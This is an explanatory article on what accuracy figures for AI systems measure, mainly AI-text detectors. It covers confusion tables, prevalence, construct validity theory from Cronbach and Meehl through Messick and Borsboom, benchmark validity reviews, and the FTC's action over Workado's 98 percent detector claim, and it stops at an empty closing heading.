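# What an AI accuracy figure measures: telling authorship, correctness and rule compliance apart

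## What an accuracy figure counts

An AI system's accuracy is the share of its outputs that match a set of reference labels, which are the answers the testers treat as right. Developers quote accuracy figures for programs that detect AI-written text, chatbots that answer factual questions and filters that remove posts from social networks. The figure depends on the labels as much as on the system, so the same outputs can match one set of labels well and another badly.

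Suppose a publication receives 1,000 texts and runs them through a program that flags 200. The publication requires anyone who submits AI-written text to say so. Its editors later establish whether a person or an AI model wrote each text, whether the submission broke the rule, and whether the text contains a factual error. They find 200 AI-written texts, of which the program flagged 180. Half of the AI-written texts, 100, broke the rule because their submitters did not disclose that AI wrote them, and the program flagged 90 of those. The editors also find 300 texts with a factual error, of which the program flagged 70. Comparing the same 200 flags with each of the three labels gives three tables.

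| Origin | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

| Compliance | Broke the rule | Kept the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Correctness | Has an error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
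| Not flagged | 230 | 570 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The program is right when it flags a text that has the property or does not flag a text that lacks it. For origin, it is right 180 + 780 = 960 times, an accuracy of 96 percent. For compliance, it is right 880 times, or 88 percent, and for correctness 640 times, or 64 percent.

A program that never flags anything would score 90 percent on rule compliance, because 900 of the texts followed the rule, so 88 percent is less impressive than it may sound. The same program would score 70 percent on correctness and 80 percent on origin. The program being tested does better than this only on origin.

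Meteorologists met the same problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6 percent were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). That doesn't make Finley's forecasts worthless, because he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and Gilbert's constant forecast would have predicted none. The program in the example likewise found 90 of the 100 rule-breakers. A trivial rule's higher score mainly shows that accuracy is a poor summary when the thing one is looking for is rare.

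### The measures in the table

Each table has four inner cells. True positives (TP) are flagged texts that have the property, and false positives (FP) are flagged texts that lack it. False negatives (FN) are texts that have the property and escaped a flag; true negatives (TN) lack it and got no flag. With N for the number of all texts, the measures are these:

| Measure | Formula | Origin | Compliance | Correctness |
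|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 96% | 88% | 64% |
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% | 23% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.5% | 12% | 19% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / N | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 45% | 35% |

The true positive rate is the share of texts with the property that the program flags, and the false positive rate is the share of texts without the property that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all the texts that have the property, and it doesn't depend on the program. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged texts that have the property.

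The true positive rate is 90 percent for both origin and compliance, so a vendor who quoted only that number could present it as a measure of either. Of the flagged texts, 90 percent are AI-written, but only 45 percent break the rule. The program works from the text and has no access to the disclosure form, so it flagged disclosed and undisclosed AI writing at the same rate, and half of the AI-written texts it flagged came from people who had followed the rule. The flags are nearly useless for judging correctness, since 35 percent of the flagged texts contain an error, compared with 30 percent of all texts.

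Different people need different measures. An editor with a flagged text needs the positive predictive value. A writer who has used no AI will care about the false positive rate, and researchers who build detectors often fix that rate first. *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a detector of AI-written text, reports the true positive rate with the detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts, on the grounds that false accusations are unacceptable in academic and forensic work.

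None of these numbers can replace the table on its own. Medical reporting guidelines call for the whole cross-table, but some studies leave it out. In the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, the reviewers tried to rebuild missing tables from the true positive rate, the true negative rate and the numbers of children with and without the diagnosis, but many studies had not reported enough to do so.

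### What prevalence does to the figures

Writing p for prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, two of the measures become:

Accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Positive predictive value = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Both contain p, so both change when the program is used on a different set of texts, even if the program behaves as before. In the example, the origin figures were a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2.5 percent. With the same rates at a publication where only 1 percent of submissions are AI-written, the program would flag 900 of the 1,000 AI-written texts in every 100,000 submissions. It would also flag 2,475 of the 99,000 human texts. About 27 percent of the 3,375 flags would be right, down from 90 percent in the example. Accuracy would rise from 96 to 97.4 percent, because the program is right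 more often on human texts and they now make up a larger share of the total.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers a detector that flags 95 percent of AI-generated essays and correctly leaves 95 percent of human essays unflagged. If half of all essays are AI-generated, 95 percent of its flags are right. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-generated, about 16 percent of its flags are right. The detector's accuracy is 95 percent in both cases, so an instructor who knows only that number cannot tell which case applies.

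These calculations make the favorable assumption that the two rates stay fixed. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), another paper on detecting AI text, set a threshold on English texts so that it would wrongly flag 5 percent of human writing. On a Spanish test set, the same threshold wrongly flagged 11.82 percent of the human texts. A change of population can therefore make an accuracy figure unreliable in two ways, by changing how common the property is and by changing how often the program errs.

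### Origin, authorship, correctness and compliance

The three labels in the example record different properties, and a fourth property, authorship, often gets mixed up with the first.

*Origin* is whether a person, a model, or a mixture of the two produced the words. *Authorship* is who is responsible for a work's content. *Correctness* is whether what a text says is true. *Compliance* is whether an act or a text follows a stated rule that applies to a given person and task.

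Four invented submissions to geography websites are enough to pull origin, correctness and compliance apart.

| The text and how it came about | Origin | Correctness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." A model wrote it for a site that accepts AI text. | AI | True | Kept |
| "The Danube flows into the Adriatic." A teacher wrote it from memory for the same site. | Human | False | Kept |
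| "The Danube passes through four capitals." The teacher drafted it and a model fixed the grammar, which the site allows. | Mixed | True | Kept |
| "The Danube rises in the Black Forest." The teacher wrote it and sent it to two sites, each of which forbids that. | Human | True | Broken |

The entry in one column does not determine the entry in another. The columns may well be correlated in a real set of submissions (careless writers might both rely on a model and skip fact-checking), but that correlation would be specific to those writers, and someone would have to measure it.

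There is no column for authorship because none of these facts determines who is an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*: contributing substantially to the work, drafting or critically reviewing it, approving the final version, and agreeing to answer for its accuracy and integrity. A person who only edits the language does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot, because it cannot be responsible for the work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies the same reasoning to systems that can carry out research on their own and holds the humans who use them accountable.

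A model can produce many of the words of a text whose only author is a person. For example, GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, generated portions of the early drafts of Schnell's own article. Schnell then rewrote most sections, checked the literature, corrected the mathematics and took full responsibility for the result. It is clear who is responsible for the article, but much harder to say who wrote its wording. Not everyone applies the journals' convention in the same way. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question in geometry, names only "OpenAI" as its author. That byline credits a company, and a reader cannot tell from it which sentences a model wrote.

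Unlike the other properties, compliance can't be judged from the text, even in principle, without knowing which rule applied to whom. In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had two policies for its peer reviewers. Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish the finished review, but not to judge the paper. The organisers told each reviewer which policy to follow, and some who preferred B could be assigned A. Two reviewers could therefore submit identical reviews polished by the same model, and only the one under Policy A would have broken the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers, who had submitted work of their own, had violated the policy on language models.

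Rules can also cover things other than who or what wrote the text. The same conference required authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, to stop them from splitting one idea across many papers, and a researcher who has never used a language model can break that rule. The 2026 rules of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, forbid authors and reviewers to make false or misleading claims, whether or not they use a model. ICLR also rejects papers that rely extensively on a language model without disclosing it. An accuracy figure for "violations" at such a conference would combine different failings, such as false claims and undisclosed model use.

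### Reference labels and constructs

In the invented example, the editors knew the truth about every text. Real testers have to use some procedure to get their labels. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts a definition of accuracy that allows for such labels: closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". A reference label is a value accepted as true, together with the procedure that produced it.

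Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, needed peer reviews that humans had certainly written, so they used reviews from 2017 and earlier, before capable language models existed. The dates are sound evidence that humans wrote the reviews, but people may write reviews differently now. The researchers thought "mixed" best described reviews that a model had expanded from a human reviewer's main points, but they counted these as violations when computing true positive rates because the model had done more than polish. Not counting them as violations would have changed the figures even with the same detectors.

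*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* labels texts by the origin of the draft, so "human" is still the right answer for a human draft that AI has heavily edited. Somebody who wants to know whether the writer used AI at all would call that answer wrong. Schnell argues more generally that a labelling rule reduces a document's whole history to one bit, and that a detector can match that bit very accurately even when the rule has little to do with the user's question.

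The user wants to know about the construct, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines as the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as honesty, health need or rule compliance. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they choose labels to stand in for it. A label can be a poor substitute even when every record is accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites the use of medical spending as a label for health need. Where people have unequal access to care, spending also reflects who could get treatment, so a system could predict spending very well while misjudging who is ill.

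*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) describes the same gap in self-driving car testing. California collected companies' reports of "disengagements", interventions during test drives in which the automated system stops driving. The counts can be correct and still not rank the companies by safety, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions.

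If two yes-or-no labels apply to the same texts, a program's accuracy on one can differ from its accuracy on the other by at most the share of texts on which the labels disagree. In the example, origin and compliance disagree only on the 100 AI-written texts whose submitters disclosed them, which is 10 percent of the pile. A program that was 96 percent accurate on origin therefore had to be at least 86 percent accurate on compliance, and it was 88 percent accurate. That minimum is weak, since a program that never flagged anything would score 90 percent on compliance. Calculating it also requires both labels, or at least knowing how often they disagree, and a tester with both labels could score compliance directly. Usually the tester has only one label, so a claim about the other needs further evidence that the two go together among the people and texts in question.

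## How measurement theory tests what a score means

Psychologists had to work out what such evidence looks like long before AI-text detectors existed. Nobody keeps a record of how anxious or intelligent a person really is, so the designer of an anxiety test has nothing clearly better than the test itself to check it against. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what publishers should investigate before they release a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained its main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a paper that later writers on validity often return to.

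### What a construct should go along with

Many tests don't need construct validation. An employer who has job applicants arrange blocks only needs the scores to predict how well people later do the job. The employer can check this by computing a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is near 0 when two measures have little to do with each other. Job performance is then the criterion, the observable outcome that the tester wants to predict. A spelling teacher doesn't need construct validation either, because the teacher can draw the test words from the list that the class had to learn. Construct validation becomes necessary when testers accept neither a criterion nor a list of tasks as fully defining the quality they want to measure.

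Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating, but it does if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. They then suppose that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition should have produced a different pattern, so it is fairly safe to drop that explanation.

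The argument depends on the tester's expectations about what goes along with anxiety and what doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl called a set of such expectations a nomological network. The network consists of statements that connect constructs with each other and with things people can observe. At least some of the statements must involve something observable, or nobody could test the claim. If an expected correlation fails to appear, the tester cannot tell from that alone whether the test, the other measure or the theory is at fault.

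A score can match a label too well. When Thurstone and Chave built a scale of attitudes toward the church, they checked that church members and people who stayed away scored differently. If the groups had not differed, that would have been evidence against the scale. But some people attend without enthusiasm and others approve of the church but don't attend, so the two groups' scores should overlap. A scale that separated churchgoers from everyone else with 100 percent accuracy would probably have been measuring attendance rather than attitudes.

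Correlations can sometimes also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that demands some creativity, 36 percent is a lower limit for the relevant part, though a tentative one because the two measures might also share something irrelevant. The estimate for the relevant part therefore ranges from 36 to 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl preferred such a range to a verdict that a test "is valid", but few researchers have followed their advice, even in psychology. Schimmack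 complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers rarely quantify construct validity in this way and that nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### Comparing traits and methods in one table

Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned the idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They observed that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire score may reflect people's honesty, but it also reflects how they fill in questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and examine all the correlations together.

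One of their examples comes from a 1930s study of schoolchildren that measured several traits using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at 0.12 with honesty as measured by word association. The classmates had apparently rated something like general likeability, or had at least let one impression affect all their ratings. Either way, a researcher who had only the ratings could not have noticed the problem.

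Campbell and Fiske looked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree strongly with measures of other traits. For example, honesty scores from two methods should correlate clearly above zero. That correlation should be higher than the one between honesty measured by one method and courtesy measured by the other, and ideally higher than the one between honesty and courtesy measured by the same method. Traits that correlate under one method should also correlate under the other.

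An invented example shows how this applies to origin, correctness and compliance. A website accepts AI-written text as long as the writer discloses it. About half the submissions are AI-written, and most of their writers do disclose it, so AI origin and rule-breaking are only loosely related. Three programs read each text and score it for AI origin, factual errors and violation of the disclosure rule. The editors judge the same three properties by other means: they go through drafts and version histories, look up the facts, and read the disclosure forms. The correlations come out like this, with the figures for the same trait measured by both methods in bold:

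| | Program: origin | Program: error | Program: violation | Editors: origin | Editors: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program: error | 0.15 | | | | |
| Program: violation | 0.85 | 0.15 | | | |
| Editors: origin | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.65 | | |
| Editors: error | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Editors: violation | 0.25 | 0.10 | **0.25** | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The bold figures should be high and the rest low, apart from some overlap between origin and violation. The error score fits this pattern well. It correlates at 0.60 with the editors' fact-checking, and no other correlation involving errors is above 0.20. The violation score correlates at only 0.25 with the editors' judgement of violations, but at 0.65 with their judgement of origin and 0.85 with the program that scores origin, so the program meant to detect violations is a second origin detector.

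When a score agrees better with an independent measure of a different trait than with an independent measure of its own, as in this example, it may be measuring the other trait. Campbell and Fiske mention such correlations as a hint of this. Both comparisons were needed to see the problem here. A developer who had only the programs' scores could have taken the correlation of 0.85 between two programs that look for misconduct as confirmation. One who compared the violation score only with the editors' judgement of violations would have found a weak positive correlation and perhaps tried to improve the program.

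The pattern is harder to spot when the traits overlap. In the 1,000-text example, where only AI-written texts could break the rule, the detector's flags correlate at 0.88 with origin and at 0.58 with rule-breaking. On its own, the second figure could be mistaken for good convergent evidence that the detector measures rule-breaking. To separate the two traits, a tester should collect many texts in which they differ, such as AI-written texts with a proper disclosure.

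Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for treating two things as the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy is the reverse, treating one thing as two because it has two names. Cronbach and Meehl describe a case of the jingle fallacy. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. People can make the same mistake with "accuracy", because they use the word both for matching labels of origin and for getting facts right.

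The invented violation score is a case of jangle. So is a test of "social intelligence", the best-known failure in Campbell and Fiske's collection. Its parts on memory for faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states correlated with each other at between 0.23 and 0.31. They mostly correlated at least as strongly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

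Such a table can show that a score overlaps little with the particular traits somebody thought to include, but as Campbell and Fiske point out, no study can show that a trait differs from every other. Nor does the table show which method is wrong when two disagree, and the human judgement may not be the right standard. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted the expansion of mercury as a measure of temperature because it agreed with what felt hot to the touch. The thermometer then proved more regular than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why it works. Nobody would now correct a thermometer by touch. Something similar might happen with an automatic score and the human labels that developers first used to check it, but people came to trust the thermometer over touch because of evidence other than the agreement between the two.

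### How scores go wrong, and the step to a decision

By 1995 validity theory covered much more than correlations. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a score can mislead. A test suffers from construct underrepresentation when it leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. It suffers from construct-irrelevant variance when something else affects the scores. For example, a history exam with needlessly difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves, and a reading test gives some pupils marks that are too high if it uses a passage they already know. Messick thought that both problems affect every assessment to some degree.

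Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the scores are claimed to measure. Skill at explaining mathematics in words is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But American mathematics teachers had defined a broader goal, "mathematical power", which includes communication. The same scores could therefore be a contaminated measure of knowledge and a reasonable measure of mathematical power. This is one reason Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself.

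Messick also counted the consequences of testing as part of the evidence, which remains controversial. If a test harms some group because its prose is needlessly difficult, the harm is a symptom of a measurement problem. He considered unwelcome results from a sound test a problem of social policy, which improving the test won't solve.

Michael Kane put the interpretation and the use of a score into the form of an argument. The tester writes out each inference and assumption on the way from what somebody did on the test to the decision about them, and then asks whether every step is plausible. For an editor who wants to reject a submission because of a detector's score, the argument might run as follows:

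1. The text got a high score, so a model probably wrote it.
2. The detector works about as well on this kind of text as on the texts in its test set.
3. The rule applied to this writer, and the writer did not disclose the use of AI.
4. Rejection is the right response to such a violation.

An accuracy figure for origin supports the first step. The second needs data from similar texts, the third depends on the rules and the disclosure form, and the fourth is a question of policy. A detector with 99.9 percent accuracy would make the first step almost certain but would not help the editor judge the third. Kane's approach is useful because it shows where evidence is missing. However, it gives no formula for combining the steps, and an argument can look complete because its author overlooked an assumption.

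### Must the attribute exist and cause the score?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this broadening of validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, they proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. The definition doesn't mention correlations with other measures. They thought researchers should study the process by which an attribute affects the score instead of how it relates to other attributes.

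The disagreement goes back to what a word like "intelligence" refers to. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, distinguishes three answers. A realist takes intelligence to be something real that people cannot observe directly but that affects how they do on tests. For an operationalist, intelligence is the procedure that yields the test score, so the score cannot be about the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl held that the word gets its meaning from a network of laws. Borsboom objects that psychology has no such network, only loosely connected and vaguely defined ideas that he calls "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl had admitted that psychologists work with half-explicit formulations, but they believed that even a sketchy network gives a construct some meaning.

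If two writers submit the same AI-written text to the website with the disclosure rule, and only one ticks the box on the form, then only the other has broken the rule. A detector that reads only the text gives both submissions the same score. By the causal definition, it therefore fails to measure compliance, even at a site where nobody ever disclosed anything and its scores matched the violations almost perfectly. Someone who relied on correlations from that site alone would conclude that it does measure compliance. Cronbach and Meehl would not have been satisfied with a single correlation either, and a good network would include the prediction that disclosed AI texts get low violation scores. But somebody has to think of including that prediction, whereas the causal definition leads directly to the decisive test of comparing identical texts that differ only in disclosure.

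An experimenter can also edit a text's style without changing its origin and see whether the score changes. This is a discriminant test by intervention, and it is more informative than a correlation because it doesn't depend on which styles happen to go with which origins in the sample.

The causal definition is harder to apply when nobody is sure that the attribute exists. Someone or something wrote each sentence, even if nobody can find out who or what. It is much less clear whether a single attribute lies behind everything people call "trustworthiness" in a chatbot. Borsboom and colleagues would presumably want that question answered before anybody calls a trustworthiness score valid, whereas a follower of Messick could gather evidence for particular uses of the score in the meantime. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, a later psychology article, distinguishes validating a test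 from evaluating the scientific theory behind a construct, and recommends that researchers stop using the nomological network as a model for evaluating the theory.

### Validity theory comes to AI

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas into the study of algorithmic fairness with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that computer systems routinely involve constructs such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime, and that some of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the data used to measure it. They also treated fairness itself as a construct. People disagree about what the word means, so two researchers can both measure "fairness" correctly and reach contradictory results.

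It was unclear how far developers of AI benchmarks had followed such advice until a team led from Oxford reviewed several hundred benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned a benchmark and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read the papers in their own fields and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what the tasks were, how its developers scored the answers and what they concluded. For example, GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts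 as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

Their main findings were these:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks with some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks compared with others on similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Benchmarks with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

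The 47.8 percent is a share of the definitions, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The 53.4 percent is, if anything, too generous, because the reviewers counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better, which is much weaker evidence than Campbell and Fiske asked for. Fewer papers compared their benchmark with a similar one, which could at least show convergence. The figure for uncertainty reveals a more basic problem, since in five out of six papers a reader could not tell whether one model's lead over another was larger than chance would produce.

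These percentages are themselves measurements, and the reviewers checked how well they agreed. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their mean agreement, by a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, was 0.524. The statistic corrects for lucky matches. If A is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers to a question, then

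kappa = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A kappa of 0 is what random guessing would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' 0.524 is only moderate, equivalent to agreeing about 76 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, or about 64 percent on a question with four options. The broad conclusion that many benchmarks lack evidence of validity would hold even if many of the answers changed, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence. The kappa is an average over 30 questions, so agreement on any one of them may have been better or worse. Reviewers seem especially likely to disagree about whether a definition is "contested".

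Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the review. The most basic is to define the phenomenon precisely or, if there is no agreed definition, to say at least what does not count. For example, developers can specify that repeating memorized answers does not count as reasoning. If the phenomenon has several components, as in 61.2 percent of the benchmarks, developers should measure them separately.

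They also ask developers to measure only the phenomenon, which restates Messick's warning about irrelevant variance. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed format that can be difficult for a model to produce, so a wrong answer may reflect bad formatting instead of bad reasoning. They suggest testing the formatting separately and letting the model try again if it gets only the format wrong.

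Bean and colleagues' advice on choosing questions deals with underrepresentation. Many developers used whatever questions were at hand, which may have unintended peculiarities. For example, the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show how well a model handles harder numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, which draws questions at random from each part of the possible range. They think a small set chosen this way can be more valid than a large one that isn't. They also recommend that developers who reuse an old dataset explain what they changed and report results on both versions.

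The advice above is for people who build benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is for people who have a score and want to know what they may conclude from it. It distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, such as reasoning ability, which has to be inferred. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might conclude that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first claim is a modest step from the evidence, and anyone who doubts it can test the system on textbook problems. The second covers much more, so it needs more kinds of evidence. It may well be true, but Olympiad scores alone are a weak reason to believe it.

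Like Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues tie validity to the claim a score is used to support, but unlike him they separate content, prediction and consequences from construct validity. Their approach is useful in practice because a benchmark score that doesn't support a claim about reasoning may still support a narrower one. A detector's developer can likewise narrow a claim by dropping the word "misconduct" and reporting how often the program recognizes AI-written text.

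### Looking for capabilities behind the scores

The researchers mentioned so far mostly judge validity by reading and reasoning. One of the authors of the benchmark review also tried to put numbers on it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, applies the statistics that psychologists developed for human abilities. A latent factor model assumes that a few unobserved capabilities produce the scores on many tests:

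Score = (loading 1 × capability 1) + (loading 2 × capability 2) + … + error

Each loading is how strongly a test depends on a capability. The researcher has only the scores, and estimates the loadings and capabilities from how the scores correlate. If models that do well on one logic puzzle also do well on the others, but not especially well on questions about films, the puzzles probably share a capability that the film questions don't require.

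With language models, this analysis has a problem that psychologists don't face. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost all the scores correlate, and the analysis yields one dominant capability that is little more than model size. This also undermines simpler checks, because two benchmarks that test quite different things may correlate strongly across fifty models of different sizes, and a developer could mistake that for convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske met a similar ambiguity in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where most of the reliable variation was common to all the measures. It might have come from general shop experience or from the multiple-choice format, and the data weren't enough to determine which.

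Computer scientists had instead used scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. In one version, they condense many benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and use these to predict scores on new tasks. Kearns objects that this method treats the scores as free of measurement error, so the summary numbers fit the quirks of particular benchmarks and are hard to interpret. Kearns combines the approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences capabilities, capabilities influence scores, and each score also contains some error.

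Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The structured model did better than the ordinary latent factor model on measures of fit that penalize unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

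That is good evidence for separating size from capability, but weaker evidence that anyone has found "reasoning" or "language understanding", because the analysis produces a column of numbers that a person has to name. Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that treating such factors as real dimensions carries a substantial burden of proof. Even a statistically sound factor could be two-thirds reasoning and one-third familiarity with a style of question, if every task in the collection used that style.

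### Whether prediction is enough

If a benchmark predicts which model will be most useful, its developers may not need this theory, just as the employer with the blocks never asked what the block test measures and didn't need to. The record of machine learning gives this view some support. Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new training method improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to improve results on new and real-world tasks too, and that shared benchmarks have given researchers a common way to measure progress.

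For many purposes the skeptic is right. Someone who must pick a model for a particular job, and can observe how well each one does it, gains little from debating the nature of reasoning. Messick likewise conceded that when a job requires reading, an exam may predict performance better if it partly tests reading.

Problems arise when people use the score where they have not observed the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl replied that a counselor usually has to forecast behavior in situations for which no correlation exists, and so has to rely on a general idea such as anxiety and on what psychologists have learned about it. A prediction can also fail in a familiar setting once the circumstances change. Suppose nine in ten of the people who used AI in the 1,000-text example disclosed it, instead of half. The detector would flag the same 200 texts, but the share of flagged texts that broke the rule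 would fall from 45 percent to 9 percent. To predict this drop when the disclosure forms changed, an editor would need to know that the detector responds to a text's origin, not only that its flags had predicted violations in the past.

What people call the figure also matters. The employer can say that block scores correlate with output on the factory floor without misleading anyone, but if the employer advertised the test as a measure of diligence, applicants could fairly ask for evidence that it measures diligence. A developer who relies on prediction alone should likewise tell readers which outcome the score predicted, for whom, and how well.

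## Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy in detecting AI text

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, took action against Workado over the accuracy figure it advertised for a program it sold, the AI Content Detector. The Arizona company, formerly Content at Scale AI, settled without admitting or denying the charges, so the details below are allegations from the FTC's *Complaint*.

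Workado told visitors to its website that its detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text came from a human or from a model such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. The detector was a public model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-generated academic writing. They had trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts by humans and by ChatGPT. Workado did no further training, but its website said the detector was trained on blog posts, essays, Wikipedia entries and more.

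The students tested their model on texts that they had not used in training, and they put the results online:

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-generated non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy but ran no tests of its own on the texts its customers submitted. The 98.3 percent figure may be sound for academic text.

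### Other texts and other generators

Workado's customers were mainly advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, and the detector was meant mainly to check marketing copy and other plain-language text. A model can learn how ChatGPT's abstracts differ from researchers' abstracts and still fail to recognize a product description written by ChatGPT. In Kane's terms, Workado had evidence that the detector worked on its test set but none that it worked about as well on the texts customers submitted.

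Even the 74.5 percent figure may be wrong for marketing copy, since the FTC describes the test texts only as non-academic. The FTC didn't need to know the right figure, because it charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it at the time. An advertiser can therefore break the law by quoting a figure without adequate evidence, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

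Workado also applied a result for one generator to several. The students had trained the model only on ChatGPT's output, but the advertisements also named GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The FTC gives no results for these other models, so its complaint shows only that Workado lacked evidence that the detector worked on them. The FTC also doesn't identify the model that produced the non-academic test texts, so part of the fall from 98.3 to 74.5 percent might come from a change of generator rather than a change in the kind of text. To separate the two effects, a tester would need abstracts from several models and marketing copy from ChatGPT.

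The FTC mentions another difference but draws no conclusion from it. The students' model sorted each text into one of two classes, while Workado's product colored each sentence red, orange or green. A single sentence contains much less evidence than a whole abstract, so an accuracy figure for abstracts is a poor guide to how much a user should trust a red label on one sentence.

### "Robotic" writing

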